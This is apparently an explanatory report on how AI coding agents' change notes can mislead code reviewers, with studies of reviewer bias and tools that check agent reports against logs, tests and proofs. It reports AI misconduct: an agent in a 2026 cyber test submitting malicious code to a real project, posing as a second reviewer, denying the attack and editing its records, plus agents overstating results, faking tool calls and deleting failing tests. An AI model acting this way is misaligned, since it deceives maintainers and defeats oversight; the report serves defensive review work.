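Training can also make a model's output more convincing without making it more correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on human approval, then gave people a few minutes to judge the models' answers. On programming problems, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points, although the models got no better at the task. People in the study judged programs rather than notes about them, but a note is even easier to make convincing because nobody can run it.

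### Reviewers who weren't thinking about security

Many reviewers don't have security in mind when they open a change. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (Braz and Bacchelli, 2022) surveyed 182 practitioners about their reviews. Only 9 mentioned security when asked which problems they focused on, although 105 worked on security-sensitive software. Once the survey mentioned security, 111 said they always considered it.

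In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, 105 of them with at least three years of professional experience, to review about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' holidays. The invitation didn't mention security. One version of the code contained an SQL injection flaw, which lets text supplied by a user become part of a database command. The other accepted a negative number where only a positive one made sense, which a user could exploit. Both flaws come from a failure to check input, and reviewers could find either one from the code they were shown.

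After the review, the researchers told everyone that the change contained a vulnerability, without naming the type. Those who had missed it could look again.

| Flaw | Reviewers | Found at first | Found after the warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 80 | 52 (65%) | 13 (16%) | 15 (19%) |
| Unchecked quantity | 66 | 14 (21%) | 7 (11%) | 45 (68%) |

SQL injection is a textbook vulnerability, but about a third of the reviewers missed it. Nearly half of the reviewers who missed it found it after the warning. They already knew about this weakness but had overlooked it, and most of them said they had needed a reminder to focus on security.

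The warning helped much less with the quantity flaw. Of the 52 people who had missed it, only 7 found it after the warning. The flaw doesn't fit a familiar pattern, so a reviewer has to wonder what would happen if somebody entered a negative number, and a general warning doesn't suggest that question.

The researchers had also planted an ordinary bug, and eight reviewers who never found the quantity flaw mistook this bug for the vulnerability. A note that draws attention to one genuine flaw could also lead reviewers to stop at the wrong problem, though in the main statistical analysis, finding the bug was not significantly related to finding the vulnerability.

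Because everyone received the warning, part of the improvement may come from looking a second time. Three people also said they had noticed the SQL injection the first time but weren't sure it was a problem.

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) avoided this difficulty by assigning 150 reviewers to four groups before the reviews began. Everyone reviewed the same 160 lines of Java for registering users, which contained two flaws. The code wrote email addresses and unencrypted passwords to an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break quickly. One group received no instructions about security, a second was told to look for security problems, and the other two received the same instruction plus a checklist. One checklist had 22 questions adapted from a checklist by the security foundation OWASP, and the other had seven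 questions chosen to fit this change.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the weak method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with 22 questions | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with 7 questions | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Across both flaws, reviewers given a security instruction detected 54% of the vulnerabilities and those without it detected 12%, so the instruction raised the detection rate about four and a half times. The paper's headline figure, that instructed reviewers were eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability, compares odds. Even the smaller ratio is a very large effect for an intervention that takes so little effort.

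Neither checklist produced a significant benefit, even though both covered the two flaws. With groups of about 40, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit, such as a real rise from 61% to 68%, but a large benefit is unlikely.

Even with the instruction, more than half of the reviewers missed the logged password. Among those who missed it in the group with the instruction but no checklist, six said they had overlooked it and four said they lacked the knowledge or experience. One reviewer, who had neither the instruction nor a reassuring note, missed the weak method and wrote, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment."

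### From an instruction to a note

Both experiments predate coding agents, and neither varied the author's description of the change. In the 2022 experiment, Braz and colleagues asked all four groups of reviewers to assume that the code compiled and that all tests passed, a typical reassurance in an agent's note. Because there was no group without this reassurance, the experiment couldn't measure whether it made reviewers less careful.

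The link between a misleading note and a missed vulnerability is therefore an inference. It is reasonable, because a short instruction greatly changed what reviewers found. But that instruction gave reviewers a purpose they hadn't had, and its effect doesn't show whether a reassuring sentence can take that purpose away.

The results apply most directly to changes whose notes don't mention security. A reviewer of a change called "simplify request handling" is in much the same position as the group that found 3% and 21% of the flaws. If the change also removes a permission check, a note that omits this may do more harm than one that makes a false claim, because nothing prompts the reviewer to think about attackers.

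A reassuring security note probably has two opposite effects. The title "Fix path traversal flaw in file downloads" reminds reviewers of security, much as the instruction did, but the claim that attackers can no longer reach other files suggests that the search is over. A reviewer might examine the download endpoint more carefully than they would without a note, and the export endpoint less carefully. An experiment that counted only the total flaws found could miss these effects because they might cancel out.

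The experiment proposed earlier, which plants a vulnerability and varies the description, would need a group with no note as well as groups with accurate and misleading ones. An accurate note that mentions `/export` reveals the vulnerability, so reviewers who see it will do better than those who see a misleading note, even if the misleading note has no effect. The experiment would show that reassurance suppressed the search only if reviewers with the misleading note did worse than those with no note. It would also need some changes without vulnerabilities, to test whether suspicious reviewers simply raise more objections. None of the studies cited here ran such a test.

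### The same code in a different context

Researchers can show an AI reviewer the same code many times and change only the words around it. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) did this with eight models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used 435 vulnerable samples of C and C++ code with 435 harmless counterparts, plus 970 vulnerable samples in Python and 1,242 in Java. Each model had to classify each sample as safe or vulnerable and explain why in at most ten words.

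The researchers varied how they framed the task, what an earlier analysis had concluded and who had written the code. Each of these had two wordings, each with a reassuring and an alarming version. The last column below gives the average difference in detection between the two versions on the C and C++ code, ignoring its direction.

| Context | Reassuring version | Alarming version | Difference in percentage points |
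|---|---|---|---|
| Framing, by consequences | Recognising safe code avoids delays | Missing a flaw can cause a breach | 25.2 |
| Framing, by aim | Verify that the code follows the guidelines | Identify violations of the guidelines | 19.6 |
| Earlier verdict | Marked safe | Marked vulnerable | 19.3 |
| Earlier checks | Passed | Did not pass | 12.0 |
| Author's seniority | Principal security engineer | New junior developer | 12.6 |
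| Author's record | Long-time contributor | First-time contributor with a rejected change | 15.3 |

Shahriar and colleagues report average effects of 33.2% for framing, 23.5% for an earlier result and 18.4% for the author's reputation across all models, languages and wordings. These figures are relative, so if a model normally catches 80 of 100 vulnerabilities, a 33.2% difference is about 27 vulnerabilities.

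The figures also combine the effects of reassurance and alarm, but only reassurance matters for false assurance. To separate them, the researchers compared each version with a neutral request to review the code. The statement about avoiding delays lowered detection by 25.4 points, while the warning about a breach hardly changed it. For the two aims, the alarming version had the larger effect. Asking a model to identify violations raised detection by 16.1 points, while asking it to verify that the code followed the guidelines lowered it by only 3.5.

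The instructions to the reviewing model had the largest effects, and the project controls these, while the author of the change normally doesn't. The statement closest to an ordinary change note was that the code had passed its security checks. In five of the six models that reacted to earlier results in the expected direction, this moved detection by an average of 4.1 points from the neutral level, compared with 11.1 for an explicit verdict of "safe". An agent's truthful report that all checks passed may therefore affect an AI reviewer fairly little, and a confident conclusion that the change is secure may affect it more.

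### More warnings, but no better judgement

A project that deliberately used one of the alarming versions, by telling its AI reviewer that every change comes from a nervous beginner, would mostly get more false alarms. In the C and C++ data, detection and false alarms rose and fell together almost exactly, with false alarms changing by 0.99 points for every point of change in detection. Precision, the share of warnings that were correct, stayed between 0.49 and 0.55.

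Suppose a model reviews 100 vulnerable samples and 100 sound ones, and flags 80 of the vulnerable samples and 75 of the sound ones. If reassuring text lowers both numbers by 20, the model flags 60 and 55. Its precision is about 52% in both cases, so a team that monitored only precision would not notice that the model had missed 20 more vulnerabilities.

Precision near one half is also a reason for caution about the whole experiment. Half of the C and C++ samples were vulnerable, so random guessing would achieve about the same precision. Models that can hardly tell the two versions apart will rely on whatever other information they have. An agent that can search the repository and run an attack has better evidence, and might rely less on the author's job title. The ten-word limit on explanations may also have restricted the models' reasoning, as Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge.

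They call the effects cognitive bias, after similar mental shortcuts in people. One objection is that an earlier failed check is real information, which a sensible reviewer would take into account. They reply that closer inspection should uncover more flaws without producing more false alarms. That shows the models weren't inspecting the code more closely, but it doesn't settle the objection, because a reviewer who can't decide from the code alone might reasonably flag code more often when it has failed an earlier check.

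The framing by consequences is much harder to defend, because a remark that false alarms cause delays produced the largest drop in detection even though it contains no information about the code under review.

GPT 5.2 missed nine vulnerabilities under two other conditions but answered "vulnerable" when the prompt attributed the code to a security expert. It named the actual flaw in only two of those cases. Two other explanations were partly right, and five were clearly wrong, including one that described a nonexistent memory problem.

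In the earlier experiments, Braz and colleagues' instruction must have improved people's search itself, because a reviewer got credit only for pointing out the planted flaw. The alarming prompts, by contrast, seem mainly to have made AI models more likely to answer "vulnerable".

The models didn't all react in the same way. Framing shifted all eight in the expected direction, but GPT 5.2 detected fewer vulnerabilities when told that an earlier analysis had marked the code vulnerable. The author's seniority barely changed how many vulnerabilities Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed, but it did change which ones. The model missed 12 only when the author was the security expert and 15 only when the author was the beginner. A team can't assume that its own AI reviewer will behave like the average, and a small average change doesn't mean that the text had no effect on the model.

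Context had more effect on the search for flaws that require following a value or a condition through the program than on the search for flaws with a recognisable pattern. The author's reputation caused an average shift of 17.0 points for the first kind and 8.6 for the second, and an earlier result caused shifts of 16.8 and 10.5. People had a similar weakness, finding the textbook SQL injection far more often than the unchecked quantity. A missing permission check also lacks a recognisable pattern, so reassuring text is probably most dangerous for this kind of security change.

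Shahriar and colleagues also demonstrated that somebody who wants a vulnerable change approved can exploit this sensitivity deliberately.

### Error and deception

A false or misleading note may be an honest mistake, as the one for the PHP patch could have been. It is deceptive if the agent has information that contradicts the note but writes it anyway to get the change accepted. The reviewer sees the same note in both cases and may stop searching for vulnerabilities at the same point.

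The difference between a mistaken agent and a deceptive one starts to matter when the reviewer asks questions. An agent that made a mistake should correct it at least some of the time when shown the evidence, but a deceptive agent can answer with more false text, so a second reassurance adds nothing to the first.

An incident in July 2026 is an extreme example of this. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was measuring how well agents could break into a simulated computer network. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs with its model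 Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and pressed the maintainer to accept it.

The accompanying text presented the change as an ordinary bug fix. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer and vouch for the code. When another GitHub user called the change malicious, the agent denied it. It then replaced the harmful part with a new version and publicly claimed to have corrected a mistake. AISI adds that the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

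A reviewer who judged this change by its text would have seen a plausible purpose, what looked like a favourable opinion from someone else, and an innocent explanation for the one visible problem. All three came from the same source. The maintainer refused the change. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but warned that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

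The agent clearly designed the false identities and the false explanation to mislead, but it is less clear whom it thought it was misleading. In reasoning quoted by iTnews, it judged that GitHub was probably real, but it still appears to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. If it believed this, it was wrong about the situation, but it was still trying to deceive them.

Later experiments make sincere confusion a less convincing excuse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. The model often used invalid justifications to conclude that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*,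 the attacks were no less frequent when the researchers told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test.

The Indian Express reports that the model never gave an incorrect justification for believing that its targets were real, an error that ordinary confusion should sometimes produce. When every error permits the next step of the attack, the conclusion is probably shaping the reasoning. AISI calls this "motivated reasoning". It falls between a simple error and a deliberate lie, because the model's stated reasons are unreliable even if it isn't concealing better ones.

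An agent's change notes could be wrong in the same way without any attack. An agent that needs to finish a task might decide on little evidence that an untested endpoint is safe, and sincerely report that it is. A reviewer could look for a pattern in such errors. If an agent's mistakes about coverage and test results nearly always make the work look more complete than it is, as in the false work reports described earlier, chance isn't a good explanation. That pattern alone doesn't show that the agent intended to deceive, though.

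It is uncertain how common the behaviour in the July incident is elsewhere. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Those replays started from a particular point in the original run, so the 83% is weak evidence of how often the model would reach that point by itself. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in models from several companies, most prominently in Mythos 5. AISI (2026) treats the incident partly as a failure of alignment, meaning that the model didn't reliably act as intended or respect its limits. Such failures could also occur outside tests of hacking ability.

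The replays also complicate using an agent's reasoning as evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. A monitor may accept the claim that "the target is simulated", just as a reviewer may accept that "no other endpoint is affected". A record of the agent's actions is harder to explain away than its stated reasons.

A maintainer can reject a false note without deciding whether the agent meant to deceive, but the agent's intent affects what the team should do next. After an honest error about one endpoint, the team can correct the claim, search for similar gaps and keep using the agent's other work with ordinary care. If there are signs of deception, the maintainers should also distrust the agent's tests, its replies and any approval from an account it might control, and they should re-examine its earlier changes, including merged ones.

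## Checking a note against evidence

A reviewer can check a change note in ways ranging from an automatic comparison that takes a few seconds to a mathematical proof. The table lists the main ones, roughly from least to most effort.

| Check | What goes in | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the stated scope with the changed files | The note and the list of files | A claimed edit is missing, or the note leaves out a changed file | Errors inside the right files |
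| Run the new test on the old and the new code | Both versions and the test | The change stops this attack | Other attacks and broken features |
| Scan again | Both versions and a scanner | A known risky pattern has gone or appeared | Flaws that the scanner has no rule for |
| Have a second model describe the diff | The diff without the note | The note leaves out a change in behaviour | Code outside the diff, and blind spots the models share |
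| Link each claim to a logged action | The note and the trajectory | The agent did what it reports and saw the results it reports | Whether the work was enough |
| Prove a property | The code and an exact statement | The property holds for every input covered | Anything outside the statement and its assumptions |

### Comparing the note with the changed files

A program can detect in seconds when a note mentions new tests but no test file has changed. It can also look for unmentioned changes to login code, permission settings or the list of packages. That second check would have revealed `pathguard`, which the inadequate path traversal note left out.

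Separate rules work better here than Gong and colleagues' combined score, because a rule flags the missing file no matter how good the rest of the note is. But comparing file names can't show whether an agent protected four endpoints or five in the same file.

### Running the test on both versions

To repeat the test in the good path traversal note, a reviewer checks out the old commit, adds only the new test file and runs it. The test should fail on the old commit and pass on the new one. The output of the failing run should show the attack succeeding, for example the server returning a file from outside the reports folder. A test that calls a function introduced by the fix will also fail on the old code, but only because the function doesn't exist yet.

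Anthropic used a similar comparison to score AI models on 21 old bugs in a database and several image and compression libraries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026). A model got credit if it submitted an input that gave different results on the patched and unpatched versions. The graders didn't have to judge its explanation. They assumed that a model with a successful input had understood the bug. However, each run allowed up to 1,000 inputs, so some successes could have been luck.

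A difference between the versions doesn't show that the new behaviour is right, as the defensive patch for PHP's `range()` illustrates. So a reviewer also needs tests of legitimate uses, which should pass on both versions.

Whoever reported the flaw can supply the attack for testing the fix. In Help Net Security's *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits*, the GitHub researcher Peter Stöckli says a person on the team checks every report its AI agents help produce. Each report includes a working demonstration that maintainers can run on their current code to confirm the problem and again on the fix, so they don't have to rely on a description that may be unclear.

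Stöckli believes this approach, together with a named contact who answers questions and helps with the fix, contributes to the team's 95% fix rate. The team has no comparison group and generally filters out less serious findings, so the figure doesn't show how much the demonstration helps.

A demonstration is weaker evidence if the agent had it while writing the fix, so a maintainer could withhold a variant of the attack from the agent and run it after the fix is written.

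In property-based testing, the tester states a general rule instead of writing one attack, and a program generates many inputs that might break it. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes an agent that infers such rules from code and has found bugs in widely used packages such as NumPy and Pandas. For the path traversal fix, the rule could be that the server never returns a file from outside the reports folder. A good generator would try `....//` and neighbouring folders with similar names. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes a related method, which makes a model write down its assumptions about the code and then tests them with generated inputs.

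### When a test result expires

Even a genuine result applies only to the code that the agent tested. The safest response to a later edit is to repeat every check, but this is slow in a large project. *Assay* (Tiwari, Vass and Singh, 2026) presents a tool that reduces how many checks must be repeated. It stores each claim, such as "tests pass", with a hash of the module that the claim is about and everything that module imports, directly or through other modules. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes whenever any of this code changes, so the claim expires only when that code is edited.

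In five public repositories, this rule required between 7.9% and 81.9% of the claims to be checked again, whereas a hash of the whole repository would have made all of them expire. A hash of the tested module alone would have missed 23% to 68% of the claims that needed checking again. The experiments were scripted and involved no AI agent, so they don't show whether the tool improves agents' work or reviewers' decisions. The rule's hash follows imports, so a changed server setting could make a test result irrelevant without making the claim expire.

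Assay also blocks a merge if fewer tests ran than before, unless a person approves it. This catches an agent that deletes a failing test, but not one that weakens the test instead.

### Scanning the code again

GitHub sells an automated form of this check. In Help Net Security's *GitHub Agentic Autofix*, Marcelo Oliveira, a vice president at GitHub, says the company's agent reruns its detection engines and the project's own tests on each fix to make sure the fix works and breaks nothing.

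The two checks can't guarantee that much, because a faulty patch can pass the existing tests. A security alert disappears when an agent removes the weakness, but also when it rewrites the code in a form the scanner doesn't recognise or adds a comment that tells the scanner to ignore the line. Oliveira recommends counting verified fixes separately from suppressed or reclassified alerts. This is also a good rule for individual notes, where "the alert no longer appears" is more accurate than "the vulnerability is fixed".

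Oliveira also reports that customers fixed their backlog of security alerts at four times the rate of a human-only baseline. That figure comes from an earlier version, which only suggested fixes. It measures how fast teams fixed alerts rather than how many fixes would withstand a determined attack.

### A second description of the same diff

To find out what a note leaves out, a project can give a second model the diff without the title, description or commit messages. The second model lists every change in behaviour, and a person or a program compares the list with the note. If a removed permission check appears in the list but not in the note, the reviewer should ask about it. The agent's code comments are harder to withhold, and one that reads "callers are already authorised" could mislead the second model just as a note could.

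Withholding the note makes sense because reassuring context can make AI reviewers flag less code. But Tiwari and colleagues warn that two models from the same provider can miss the same problems. A model can also describe an edit correctly without recognising that it matters for security. And a description of the diff won't mention `/export` because `/export` isn't in the diff.

Giving the second model a security rule to check may therefore be more useful than asking for a description. Help Net Security reports that in Anthropic's test on the 21 bugs, Claude Mythos 5 found 11 when it reviewed only the code and 20 when it also knew which rule the code was supposed to follow. When the model tried to write an informal proof that the code was correct, it found 8 without the rule and all 21 with it.

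These gains are probably larger than a reviewer would see in practice, because the researchers supplied the rule that each bug was known to break. Some models may also have remembered the bugs from their training data. When asked without seeing any code, Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten bugs disclosed by the end of 2024. Even without the rule, the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 found five of the nine bugs that no model recalled, so memory doesn't explain all of its success.

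For the path traversal fix, a reviewer could give the second model the whole repository and ask whether every endpoint that opens a file follows the rule of refusing paths outside the reports folder. This rule should come from the project's maintainers, because a rule taken from the agent's note will repeat any misunderstanding the agent had of the flaw.

### FaithDetector

None of these checks can show whether the agent searched for other endpoints or only said so. Finding out requires comparing the note with the trajectory. FaithDetector, a tool that Yang and colleagues built with GPT-6 Astra, automatically compares an agent's complete report with the relevant part of the trajectory before it.

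1. It identifies the claims in the report that can be checked.
2. It compares each one with the records, looking for the four kinds of false claim that the team had found earlier, such as overstated success and evidence from the wrong version.
3. It labels each claim faithful or unfaithful, and gives an excerpt, the evidence and a reason.

The tool has no access to anything that happened after the report, such as a user's complaint that the feature still fails. The team tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 of the reports they had labelled by hand. For comparison, they gave the same model the same reports and trajectories with a one-line request to find unfaithful claims.

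| | FaithDetector | One-line request |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |
| Precision on unfaithful claims | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Recall on unfaithful claims | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Caught, of 100 unfaithful claims | 87 | 60 |
| Missed, of 100 unfaithful claims | 13 | 40 |
| False alarms in the same reports | 9 | 16 |

F1 combines precision P and recall R into one number:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

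FaithDetector's F1 was 88.91% for unfaithful claims and 97.21% for faithful ones, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. The last three rows of the table are calculated from the precision and recall. If the tool flags 87 of 100 unfaithful claims and 90.93% of its flags are correct, it flags about 96 claims in total, about 9 of them wrongly.

In one report, an agent said that it had built a list with "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more entries only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector flagged the error, but the one-line request did not. In another, the agent said that an install command had created a file. That command normally creates the file, which hadn't existed before. FaithDetector still flagged the claim because the agent had never confirmed it, though a reviewer can resolve an alarm like that in seconds.

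The 13 missed claims are a bigger problem for security. In this test, about 3% of the claims that passed were unfaithful. If a report had five passing claims and that rate applied to each independently, the chance that at least one was unfaithful would be about 16%. The real figure is probably lower, because unfaithful claims tend to cluster in the same reports.

The precision also depends on how often the agents' claims are unfaithful. In this test, about one claim in five was. If one in twenty were unfaithful and the tool made errors at the same rates, about a third of its alarms would be false.

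The test left out claims that the team couldn't settle from the records, so real reports will contain harder cases. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that their labels may share the detector's errors, and they haven't tested whether its warnings change anyone's decision. They warn against using the tool carelessly in training, since an agent rewarded for passing it may learn to evade it. An agent rewarded only for avoiding false claims could also learn to leave out real progress.

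The greatest practical obstacle is that outside reviewers seldom receive the trajectory. Contributors have good reason to withhold it, because it can contain passwords and private code. Such credentials had to be removed from SWE-chat, the collection of sessions used in this test, before it was published. The developer who ran the agent could run the detector and attach the result, but the maintainer would then have to trust the developer.

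A reviewer who has the trajectory can also check the note without a detector. Yang and colleagues turn their four categories into questions, and the table shows those questions applied to the path traversal fix.

| Possible error | Question | For the path traversal fix |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | Which outcomes and conditions has the agent established? | Does the evidence cover `/export`? |
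| Misreported observation | What does the record show? | Did the old code return a file from outside the folder, or did the test fail for another reason? |
| Misattributed evidence | Does the evidence belong to this version? | Did the test run on `e7b05512fa3c`? |
| Faulty explanation | What supports this cause? | Does the attack fail when the path check is the only change? |

### Following a claim back to its evidence with LEDGER

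*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool that helps the reviewer reach a verdict, whereas FaithDetector gives the reviewer one. LEDGER runs alongside the agent and copies the record of the session unchanged. A model then groups the entries into steps and phases and adds labelled links between them. A link can show that a command produced a file, that a test checked an edit, or that a result supports a claim. The reviewer starts from a claim in the final report and follows the links back to the original output.

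In the good path traversal note, the agent says it searched for every call that opens or sends a file. With LEDGER, the reviewer could trace that sentence to the search command. If the agent had searched only for `open(`, the reviewer would see that the search could have missed an endpoint that sends files with another function.

One of the two examples in the paper shows a similar benefit. An agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, and mentioned one passing test run in its final status. The links showed that the first run had covered only the main behaviour. The agent had later noticed that the function might receive a missing node, added a check and tested it separately. The two stages look like a single piece of work in the finished diff.

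Only the copied records are fully dependable. The links are a model's interpretation, and Kim and colleagues warn that they can be incomplete or wrong. The interface therefore keeps the original records visible. Both examples are demonstrations, and the team did not test whether reviewers with LEDGER find more errors or work faster.

FaithDetector and LEDGER also depend on an accurate log. Agents have faked tool calls, so the software that runs the agent's commands should write the log. Tiwari and colleagues recommend that this software sign each entry with a secret key that the agent never sees.

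### What a proof covers

A formal proof can show that a program has a certain property for every input the proved statement covers, not just the inputs somebody tested. A program called a proof checker verifies each step, so a reviewer doesn't have to trust the agent that wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is therefore a good task for language models, because the checker rejects any invalid step, however convincing it sounds.

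Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). Nobody could review that much text, but a reviewer only needs to understand what the proofs establish.

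EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the limits of the proofs, which cover 239 entry points where small test programs feed input to a library. They show that the compiled program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for inputs under 64 MB, assuming a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* adds that the programs are single-threaded and include all the library code they need.

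A change note could state such a result in one sentence: "For every input under 64 MB, this test program exits normally on the modelled system." This claim is much narrower than "this library is secure" because it doesn't cover functions the test program never calls, programs with several threads, or versions built for other processors. Within those limits it is very strong, because it covers every such input. One bug the project found in an image decoder required about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory, which ordinary tests would rarely use.

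The proofs also wouldn't rule out path traversal, because a server can send an attacker its password file without crashing. Ruling it out would require proving a different statement, for example that every file the server sends comes from the reports folder. Somebody would still have to check that the statement covered `/export`.

A proof can also depend on unproved software. In the blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes tested a verified version of the compression library zlib with generated inputs. The tests exposed a buffer overflow in the runtime of Lean, the language used for the proof. In a buffer overflow, a program writes beyond the memory set aside for it. The Ethereum Foundation lists what readers of another set of Lean proofs still have to trust, including the tools that translated the code into Lean, the wording of the theorems and any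 assumptions behind them. A note that cites a proof should therefore give the theorem in plain words, its assumptions and the commit it applies to.

Despite these gaps, writing a proof can reveal flaws that a model's review misses. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that formal verification of parts of the Monad blockchain uncovered bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed.

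### Reading the diff first, with security in mind

Projects can also have reviewers read the diff before the agent's note, so that they form an opinion before seeing any reassurance. But a diff is hard to follow without knowing its purpose. A reasonable compromise is for the reviewer to start with the original bug report, then read the diff and write down what it appears to change and where else the same flaw might exist. The reviewer then reads the agent's note and looks for differences. This is practical for a small security fix but probably not for a change to fifty files.

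The case for this reading order is inferred from how strongly context affects reviewers. The experiments by Braz and colleagues and by Shahriar and colleagues did not vary the order.

There is much stronger evidence for explicitly telling reviewers to look for security problems. Braz and colleagues tested such an instruction against a comparison group and found a large effect. A project can add this instruction to its review page. Reviewers might stop noticing it if it appears on every change, so the project could show it only when the changed files suggest a security risk.

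### Sorting changes by risk

Doing all of this for every change could easily use up the time the agent saved. Suppose a team receives 100 agent-written changes a week. A full check takes an hour, so fully checking every change would take 100 hours. The automatic checks need only two minutes of a person's attention per change. If 10 of the changes affect a protection, and the team fully checks those and runs only the automatic checks on the other 90, the total falls to 13 hours.

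This works only if the team can recognise those 10 changes. It shouldn't rely on the note, since an agent may give a harmless title to a change that removes a permission check. An AI model's own risk rating is also a poor guide. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports on 27 published vulnerabilities that Claude Mythos Preview had found and rated. The model rated eight as critical, but outside review upheld only one of those ratings. Across all 27, it overstated the severity of 13 and understated one. One attack that the model called critical required a privileged internal credential, so the maintainers rated it 2.3 out of 10.

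Those ratings were for flaws in other people's code. An agent might make the opposite mistake about its own changes. In either case, the code often doesn't show who can reach it or what access an attacker would already need.

The tool by Tiwari and colleagues calculates risk from the code's history and structure instead:

risk = ½ × min(1, commits in 90 days / 20) + ½ × min(1, modules that import it / 10)

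The tool combines this score with the number of modules that a change could affect. Low-risk changes need only passing tests, while those at the highest risk level also need a person's approval. The formula is easy to compute and hard to sway with a persuasive explanation, but it measures how often a module changes and how widely it is used, not whether it protects anything. For example, a login module with two commits in 90 days and one module that imports it scores 0.1, while a text-formatting module with twenty commits and ten importers scores 1.

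Oliveira's criteria are closer to what a security team needs. They are whether there is evidence that attackers are exploiting a flaw, whether attackers can reach it in the running application, and how important the affected system is. Oliveira recommends them for working through old alerts, but the last two also suit new changes. A project could combine them with simple rules about which files a change touches.

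| Type of change | Checks |
|---|---|
| Documentation and interface text | Comparison with the changed files |
| Ordinary code | The same, plus existing tests, a new scan and a blind description |
| Login, permissions, encryption, untrusted input, new packages or release settings | The same, plus tests on both versions, claims linked to the log, and a reviewer told to look for security problems |
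| Small, stable components that many systems rely on | The same, plus property-based tests or a proof |

Changes to a test belong at the same level as changes to the code it covers, because an agent can delete a test that would have caught an attack.

Any such rules will put some dangerous changes in the wrong row. The team in the example could fully check a random 5 of the other 90 changes each week, which would bring the total to about 18 hours. If the team finds that a change classed as ordinary removed a permission check, it should correct its rules and look again at similar changes it has already merged.
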